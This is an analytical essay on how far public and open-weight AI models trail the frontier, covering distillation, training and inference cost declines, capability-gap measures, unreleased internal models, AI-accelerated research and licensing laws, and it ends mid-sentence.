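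In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with the 20 billion his own team used for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. He thinks that much data could have meaningfully improved a model, but that DeepSeek collected too little to matter.

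The practice has continued. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

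### How many months does distillation save?

Nobody has directly measured how much distillation shortens the wait, but the cost formula gives a rough idea of what is possible. If costs otherwise fall by a factor of *r* each year, and distillation cuts the cost of a level by a factor of *s*, the wait shortens by ln *s* / ln *r* years. A threefold saving shortens it by almost six months if costs otherwise fall tenfold a year, and by a year if they fall threefold.

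Both figures are probably too high. They assume the saving applies to all of training, but the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the compute at this stage, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them. A developer also has to work out how to use the teacher's answers, which sometimes make the student worse.

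Researchers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. Lambert did not consider it a crucial factor in their abilities, and he thought its effect would be hard to measure as a time gap. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, he wrote in Interconnects that distillation from American models had made a relatively small contribution at most. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think its influence is plausibly significant. They single it out from other American sources of Chinese ability, such as smuggled chips and espionage, partly because they consider it fixable. Both views are consistent with distillation saving a few months, but the evidence for any particular number is poor.

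People also dispute whether distilled models are as good as they look. The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that they only appear to match the original on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Distillation does not limit the student's ability to a fixed level, because a developer can combine the teacher's answers with other data and reinforcement learning.

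When a company withholds a model, rivals can't collect its answers to train their own models, but the company still can. Lambert notes that frontier companies keep some models internal to generate training data, and he credits this kind of distillation for a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of its larger Claude Opus. A restricted model can therefore help its developer sell the public a cheaper model of equal ability sooner.

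### Published methods and staff who change employer

A follower also saves money by copying methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but said almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that frontier companies' improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. Rivals can also discover the same method independently or reconstruct it from public information.

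Sometimes knowing that something works is enough for others to build something similar. When Google DeepMind revealed its protein model AlphaFold 2, academics knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months they had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had several imitators within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Cloutier and colleagues see the same pattern in each era of AI, in which one company makes an advance and the others identify it, reverse-engineer it and build it into their own models.

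A follower that copies the leaders still has to spend a lot. Ho notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently cannot just follow a known recipe. The leaders also learn from their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

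Kimi K3 shows how long a published idea can take to reach a frontier-scale model. One of its main components, which reduces the memory and computation needed for long texts, builds on work published in late 2024, about a year and a half before K3 came out. Another lets each layer of the model draw selectively on earlier layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that this saved 20% of training compute in Moonshot's experiments. Moonshot had published both methods before it launched K3, so any competitor can use them. Moonshot says that all its changes to design, data and training together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier.

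Some methods don't spread beyond the company that developed them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, separating the effect of compute on a model's exam score from the effects of its release date and developer. Methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period. Individual companies also had lasting advantages. A typical small developer would need 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same result, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek.

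Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Shared methods and company secrets contributed about equally. Some of these secrets may be distillation, because Mertens and colleagues count a company's teacher models as secrets. Microsoft, for example, is known for small models trained on machine-written text, and an outsider could copy that approach without hiring anyone from Microsoft.

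### More post-training of an existing base model

Post-training starts from a base model, which a developer produces by pre-training on a vast amount of text. A developer with a good base model can keep improving it through post-training without paying to pre-train a new one.

OpenAI similarly used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on longer post-training of a smaller model, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Post-training is also used to make reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models improved results on some benchmarks as much as the Transformer had. On difficult science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models needed about a tenth of the training compute to reach the same score.

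Post-training also shortens the interval between releases. Moonshot reportedly used the same base model for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out three months apart. Once a company publishes a base model's weights, others can also start from them and skip the most expensive stage of training.

Some of this saving only shifts the cost elsewhere. A reasoning model writes much longer answers, so its users pay more for each one. Reinforcement learning also takes considerable compute, which most estimates of training compute leave out because companies rarely disclose it.

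### How fast does training get cheaper?

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls differ by more than a factor of ten. A widely cited 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of three a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about four from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The highest figures come from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), an analysis for the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which studies how to regulate advanced AI.

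| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed level | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and other researchers, 2024 | 3× (range 1.5× to 64×) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (range 1× to 50×) | Mostly pre-training |
| Mertens and colleagues | At least 6× | Major developers, one low exam score, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | Ho's best guess for all training |
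| Scher | 16× to 60× | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 |

The yearly rate for Mertens and colleagues is calculated from their 50-fold fall, assuming the fall took all 26 months that their data covers after a model first reached that score.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier, which is how much further better methods would take the leading developers without extra compute. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed for a level falls after someone first reaches it. It can be faster because followers can distil the first model and already know that the level is possible. Catch-up is the relevant rate for forecasting when the public will reach a given level.

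To measure catch-up, Scher took 13 score levels on an index of benchmarks. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from about 2× to 30,000×, with a median of 16×. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was 57×.

A critic in the comments argued that a method with such scattered results could not be reliable. The critic also suspected that the result was driven by two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, because any later model would look efficient next to them. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remain, including that newer developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also save training compute partly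 by using more compute for every answer.

Scher and the critic disagreed less than it seemed from the argument. For one level of ability, Scher predicted that the compute needed would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

The low estimates have problems too. A rate based only on pre-training misses the gains from reasoning and much of the gain from distillation. The statistical studies also tend to assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and Ho reports that this assumption alone could have made one of his estimates up to nine times too high. All the estimates rely on scarce data because the leading companies no longer disclose how much compute they use.

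The lag of open-weight models behind the leader gives a rough check on how fast costs fall. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's training budget reaches the leader's level eight months later, the cost of reaching that level must have fallen at a rate of about 30× a year. With a third of the budget and the same lag, the rate is only about 5×. The true difference in training budgets is uncertain, so this check rules out little, but a rate as low as 3× is hard to reconcile with a large difference. A reasonable central estimate for catch-up is 10× a year, and anything from 3× to 30× would be unsurprising.

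### What happens to the price of using a model?

A model is trained once, but someone has to pay for computing every time it answers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured how the price of a given quality of answer changed between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, it multiplied the number of tokens used on a test by the lowest price any company charged for them. It then estimated how much the price of a constant score fell each year, using only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones.

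| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

The result for software is weak because it rests on 13 data points. Its interval includes 1×, which would mean no change at all.

How fast the price falls depends heavily on the performance band. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching a score in the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest band. Prices in the middle band, which covers scores from 40% to 60%, dropped abruptly, probably because of competition, which makes their rate of decline hard to estimate well.

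Developers may use distillation and other efficient designs more in stronger models, which would help explain the difference. A new level also tends to be expensive when a company first reaches it, which leaves more room for savings. A newly restricted model's level would be in the highest band, so the price of that level would probably fall fast at first and more slowly later.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also examined why prices fell. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a factor of a little over three for better algorithms, data and design. On the mathematics test, prices fell much faster across all models than across open-weight ones, which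 suggests that closed developers were also cutting their profit margins.

Other researchers have found much faster falls, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level of ability, and OpenAI has called a factor of 40 a reasonable estimate. Such figures usually refer to the price per token, but newer models often use many more tokens. Scher gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, needed about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. It still cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and its answers were much longer.

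For the same reason, the price of running the best model at any given time has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, a version of OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 for each puzzle in a reasoning test. The public can therefore get last year's level of ability for much less than it cost then, while this year's best model may still be too expensive.

### From the data centre to the home computer

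A model with 32 billion parameters, like DeepSeek's larger student, takes up about 16 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. If that pattern has held, a model that matches Claude Fable 5 on standard tests should run on such a card by about June 2027.

The match may cover fewer abilities than it seems to, because small distilled models keep skills such as mathematics much better than broad knowledge. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and retain the same range of abilities. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as a 32-billion-parameter model, so fitting all its abilities into a model that size on a home computer within a year would come close to what he doubts is possible.

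The main obstacle to running Kimi K3 itself is memory. The model has 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 for each token. Each token therefore uses an estimated 50 billion parameters, under 2% of the total. This saves computation but very little memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be ready. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1,400 gigabytes, the memory of 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

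Memory is also scarce in 2026 because AI data centres are buying so much of it. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability, but they don't help a user who can't get enough memory to load the model.

Most people will therefore use a model like Kimi K3 through a company that hosts it. Thousands of customers can share one copy of the weights, so each pays only a small part of the cost of the memory. Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, less than a third of Fable 5's price. But K3 also reasons at length, and what matters to a user is the price of a finished task:

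| Model | Average cost per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $0.47 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $1.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | $2.75 |

Kimi K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5 but only 9% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored slightly higher. For ordinary work, downloadable weights saved the public little compared with the cheaper of the two leading closed models.

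## Can the public catch up with old levels while the frontier pulls further ahead?

Yes. If the public stays six months behind, it reaches every level six months late but never has the strongest model. Whether the gap also grows depends partly on how we measure it. The gap between two models can grow when we compare the longest tasks they can finish, even as it shrinks when we compare their success at one fixed task. It also depends on whether developers can use their unreleased models to extend their lead faster than rivals can copy them.

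### A constant lag under three shapes of progress

If the public trails the frontier by a constant *L* years, its level is *P*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*), and the gap depends on how the frontier level *F* grows. If the frontier rises by *b* points a year, the gap stays at *bL* points. If the frontier doubles every *d* years, the ratio between the two levels stays at 2^(*L*/*d*), but the difference also doubles every *d* years. If the measure has a maximum that the frontier approaches, the public approaches it too, and the gap shrinks toward zero.

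Suppose the length of task a model can finish doubles every six months, and the public is six months behind. When the public's best model can finish 8-hour tasks, the frontier model can finish 16-hour tasks. A year later, the public's best model can finish 32-hour tasks and the frontier model 64-hour tasks. The frontier model still handles tasks twice as long, but the difference has grown from 8 hours to 32.

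The table shows this pair on three measures. The index rises 14 points a year, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. "Task length" means the length of tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. The last column assumes that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long, a ratio reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Time | Index (public, frontier) | Task length (public, frontier) | Success on an 8-hour task (public, frontier) |
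|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150, 157 | 8, 16 hours | 50%, 64% |
| 1 year | 164, 171 | 32, 64 hours | 77%, 86% |
| 2 years | 178, 185 | 128, 256 hours | 92%, 95% |
| 3 years | 192, 199 | 512, 1,024 hours | 97%, 98% |

The gap between the same models is constant in the first column, grows in the second and nearly disappears in the third. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that none of these columns is more correct than the others. No scale of AI ability has units that represent the same increase at every point, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

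The lag avoids this problem because it depends on the scale only for the order of the models. Stretching or squeezing a scale changes every gap on it, but not which model first reached a given level, or when.

### The argument of "Two AI Metrics Diverged"

A follower with a fixed budget is in a worse position than one with a constant lag. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed-budget follower with a leader whose training spending triples each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods. At the growth rates the paper uses, effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grows 3.8-fold a year for the follower and 11.4-fold for the leader.

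They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two such developers eventually vanishes, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Formally, a measure *S* of effective compute is meek if

*S*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *S*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

for any starting compute *C*₀ and any growth factors *b* > *a* > 1. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without one is meek, under a mild condition, only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*. That is a severe requirement, because raising compute a hundredfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations, increases log log *C* by only 2%.

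Many measures of the first kind are closely related to a measure of the second. If a task consists of independent steps and a model fails each with probability *ε*, the longest task it finishes half the time has about 0.69/*ε* steps. A follower with a 2% error rate can manage about 34 steps, and a leader with a 1% rate can manage 69. If both later cut their error rates by 90%, the gap in error rates shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1, but the gap in task length grows from about 35 steps to almost 350.

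The appropriate measure depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe a software engineer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours. This engineer cares only about the agent's success rate within that interval. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so the leader's advantage eventually stops mattering. Another engineer, who wants to hand over the longest possible project, will always benefit from the stronger model.

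In this model, the follower moves along the leader's path at about 55% of the leader's speed. It takes 3.6 years to reach a level that the leader reached in two, and 7.3 years to reach one that the leader reached in four. The follower therefore eventually reaches the level of every model the leader builds, but waits longer each time.

Even on a measure where the gap eventually closes, it first grows. The constants in the paper's appendix imply that the follower's success rate on one-hour tasks is furthest behind in late 2026, by 34 percentage points, and still trails by 7 points in early 2031. For four-hour tasks, the gap peaks at about 47 points around the start of 2028. Fogelson and colleagues present their curves as illustrations, and the seven-month doubling time they use is longer than recent estimates. But the curves do show that the gap can widen for years before it closes.

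### What ECI scores and task lengths show

The ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. A follower with a fixed budget should gain less than 8 ECI points a year while the frontier gains 14. The table compares five leading open-weight models with the best closed model at the time, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

| Open-weight model | ECI | Best closed model then | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
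| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 4.2 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 155.1 | 6.9 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.0 | 162.5 | 10.5 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |

Between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, the best open-weight score rose by about 12 points a year and the closed frontier by about 13. The gap grew by 2 points in those 18 months, but would have grown by about 9 if open-weight developers had been on a fixed budget. The leading ones are therefore much closer to a constant lag than to a fixed budget, presumably because they also spend more each year and copy what works. The gap was 10.5 points in June and Kimi K3 halved it a month later, so no single release is good evidence of a trend.

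Data on task lengths are much thinner. A comment on *How far behind are open models?* reports that METR's last test of a Chinese model covered the November 2025 version of Kimi K2. That model could finish 58-minute tasks half the time, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the Kimi model, managed about five hours, or roughly five times as long. The lag is similar on both measures, at about eight months by task length and seven by the ECI, although a fivefold difference in task length sounds much larger than four points on the ECI.

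Task-length estimates for more recent models are too uncertain for this comparison. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's tests contained few tasks that long.

The gap in capability also depends on how fast the frontier advances. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that the length of tasks models can handle was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the older pace, a frontier six months ahead of the public handles tasks 1.7 times as long, and at the newer pace 3.2 times as long. The ratio can therefore nearly double even if the public stays six months behind.

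Multiplying task length by the same factor does not add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

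Different tests can also put different models ahead, and then even the lag depends on which test is used. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that two models that roughly tie on the ECI differed by 17 percentage points on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

### The internal frontier

All these comparisons use announced models, but the best models inside companies are usually further ahead. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it.

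The interval was similar for a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) evaluated an early version and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the model came out. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable 5.1 had gone on sale only three weeks earlier, so Anthropic already had a stronger model than the one subscribers had just received.

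At OpenAI the overlap was even closer. On 8 September 2026, four days after ChatGPT Plus subscribers got GPT-6 Astra, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) notes that the proof came from about 10,000 agents running at once on an unreleased model, which OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

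Unreleased models are also useful to the companies that build them. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, wrote that before its general release, Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage and had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. He was promoting a new product, so the figure deserves some scepticism.

### Could AI-assisted research widen the lead?

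If a better model speeds up AI research, a company that has it first can build the next one sooner. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. Those with Fable 5 matched what the others achieved in eight hours in about 4.4, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

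If only half of a company's research is work of this kind and the rest takes as long as before, making that half 1.8 times as fast makes the company's research about 1.3 times as fast overall.

The best evidence on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about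 80% of the current acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration.

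Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. If that is right, some of what makes Anthropic faster has not yet spread to its rivals.

Suppose a leader speeds up from 14 to 28 ECI points a year when the public is 7 points, or six months, behind. If the lag stays at six months, the gap doubles to 14 points. If the public instead continues at 14 points a year, the gap reaches 21 points after one year, and the public needs another year and a half to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year.

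### Why the lead may not keep growing

Competitors can also use AI for research, and they can pay for any model that is on sale. Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. The leader's special advantage comes from the difference between its internal model and the best one its rivals can use. A release removes most of that difference, unless the public version is deliberately worse at AI research, as Fable 5 reportedly was at launch. Liberty asks whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads.

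Among announced models, the frontier doesn't seem to have pulled further ahead so far. Between the releases of Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, which both fall within the period of Anthropic's acceleration, the closed frontier gained 12 ECI points and the open-weight frontier gained 11.

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) was surprised by how close open-weight models had stayed, given how much more the leading American companies spend. He suggested diminishing returns might be the reason. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold larger budget adds a fixed number of points, and the gap grows only if the ratio between the budgets grows. Lambert expected open-weight models to remain six to nine months behind and the best closed models to keep making new kinds of work possible.

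More activity inside a company also doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September, its researchers' agents could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, and that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

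Judgement may be one of them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can easily train models on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training them to choose a good research direction is harder because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

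In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) goes further and argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how much real work the frontier models can do. Extrapolations from ECI scores suggested that the best models in September could finish 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside the company. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison isn't entirely fair if some real requests are impossible for any model or person to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. But if he is even partly right, the leaders' advantage in practical research is smaller than their benchmark scores imply.

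AI is probably speeding up the leaders, but there is little sign yet that it is leaving the best open-weight developers behind. That could change if the most useful models stay internal for longer.

### When is an old level good enough?

For many purposes, the public needs only a certain absolute level of capability. Someone who wants a letter translated correctly gains nothing from a model that can also prove theorems. Chess programs reached this point long ago. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a person who wants a stronger opponent doesn't need a supercomputer.

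In a match between two chess programs, however, relative strength decides the result. A standard formula gives a player of strength *γ*₁ a chance of *γ*₁/(*γ*₁ + *γ*₂) of beating a player of strength *γ*₂. If the frontier program stays twice as strong, the public's program wins one game in three, however much both improve. If the ratio grows to ten, it wins one in eleven. The same applies when traders compete for a deal or companies bid for a contract that goes to the best performer. A tiny advantage can win the whole contract, so the frontier may keep its value even when the measured gap has almost vanished.

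An attacker's absolute and relative abilities both matter in cyberattacks. An attacker exploiting a known flaw in an unpatched computer needs a model that can do it, and a stronger model elsewhere doesn't protect the victim. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges mostly test this absolute ability because they have no active defenders. Relative ability also matters when the defender uses a better model to find flaws first and respond to intrusions.

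A single score cannot show who has the advantage in cybersecurity, because attack and defence draw on different skills. Fogelson and colleagues point out that one model may be slightly better at finding flaws, which can help attackers, while another is better at writing patches or detecting intrusions. A defender whose model has the higher overall score could still lose to an attacker whose model is better at the skill the attack requires.

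## What could delay the public for years, or stop it altogether?

Laws, a shortage of money or chips, and developers' own decisions can all keep the public from reaching a restricted model's level. None of the barriers in place at the end of 2026 looks strong enough to do so permanently, because each limits only some of the developers who could release such a model. The public would probably have to wait several years only if a rule or shortage affected nearly all of those developers at once.

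### Six developers or one rule

Suppose six developers could each release a model at a given level, and each has a 30% chance of doing so in any one year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁶ ≈ 88%.

If one rule governs all six, so that either all of them may release or none may, the chance is only 30%. The difference grows over time:

| Who decides | Chance of a release within one year | Within three years |
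|---|---|---|
| Six developers, independently | 88% | 99.8% |
| Two developers, independently, because something blocks the other four | 51% | 88% |
| One rule for all six, which its makers reconsider every year | 30% | 66% |
| One rule for all six, which its makers never reconsider | 30% | 30% |

Suppose six developers could each independently make this level of capability public. To keep the yearly chance that at least one does so below 10%, each developer's chance would have to be under 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a level that many developers can reach is so hard to keep from the public.

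Real developers are only partly independent. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so one decision by the Chinese government could stop several of them at once. But more developers can reach a fixed level of capability as it gets cheaper to reach. With twelve independent developers, the chance of a release within a year is almost 99%.

### Laws that license or block releases

A licensing law would require developers to get permission before they release a model. Amodei proposed such a system in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, with the US aviation regulator as his example. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a dangerous release.

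A licensing law could delay the public by weeks or by many years, depending on the tests it required. The voluntary US framework of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through all the regulatory stages in the United States and Europe.

A safeguarded release could eventually pass, because the developer can add filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Nobody can recall published weights, so a law that required every release to be reversible would effectively ban publishing weights above its threshold.

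No such law was in force in the United States in early December 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model. The export-control order of June 2026 showed that the government can cut off a model without a new law. But the voluntary framework doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

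This may change. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, promised to make AI regulation a top priority for their new majority (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A developer could then face a stricter rule in one state than in the rest of the country.

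Other countries have different priorities. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the European Union's voluntary code recommended the same core safety measures for open and closed models, while China's rules concentrated on content, intellectual property and users' rights. With no common standard, one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous to publish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reported that there were still no agreed risk thresholds for open-weight models.

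In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that bans on open models are impossible to implement in practice. If the United States banned open models above some amount of compute, another country would eventually train and release them, and they would enter the American market with less oversight. Many governments could afford to train a model near the frontier, because training costs little compared with running a model for large numbers of users.

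A national ban probably wouldn't stop the public permanently, but it could keep law-abiding users from a model for years. Most people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 only through a company that hosts it, and cloud companies would obey a ban. A ban would probably do much less to stop a well-funded criminal group with its own hardware.

### Developers who stop publishing weights

Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Anyone can still pay to use the model, at $1.50 per million input tokens, so Alibaba has ruled out only open-weight access. It also promised smaller Qwen4 models soon and plans to publish their weights, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026).

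The decision is a smaller change than it seems. A post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that Qwen3.8-Max, from August, was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba published. Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba reported, and Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days earlier, so people who need a downloadable model probably lost little.

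Whether other developers will follow Alibaba depends on what they gain by releasing. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, model this choice for two competing developers. "Release" here means putting a new version on sale, not publishing weights. Each month, a developer either pays a fixed cost *F* to release a version at the research frontier or keeps selling its current version, which falls further behind. Developer *i*'s share of the market is

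*s*ᵢ = e^(*θk*ᵢ) / (*A* + Σⱼ e^(*θk*ⱼ)),

where *k* is the capability of a developer's version, *A* stands for open-weight models and other alternatives, and *θ* measures how much buyers care about capability. The developer gains by releasing when the extra profit it expects, now and in later months, is greater than *F*.

Buyers respond strongly when a model falls behind. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch models, a frontier version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks, mostly to rivals' newer models. At the estimated *θ*, a developer with 27% of the market that falls about three and a half months behind drops to 14%. If it keeps 60 cents of each dollar as profit, winning back those 13 points earns it a monthly profit of about 0.65% of the market's annual revenue. A release that costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue therefore pays for itself in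 about a month, while one that costs 4% takes about six months, and rivals may have moved ahead again by then.

The model therefore predicts fewer releases when each one costs more:

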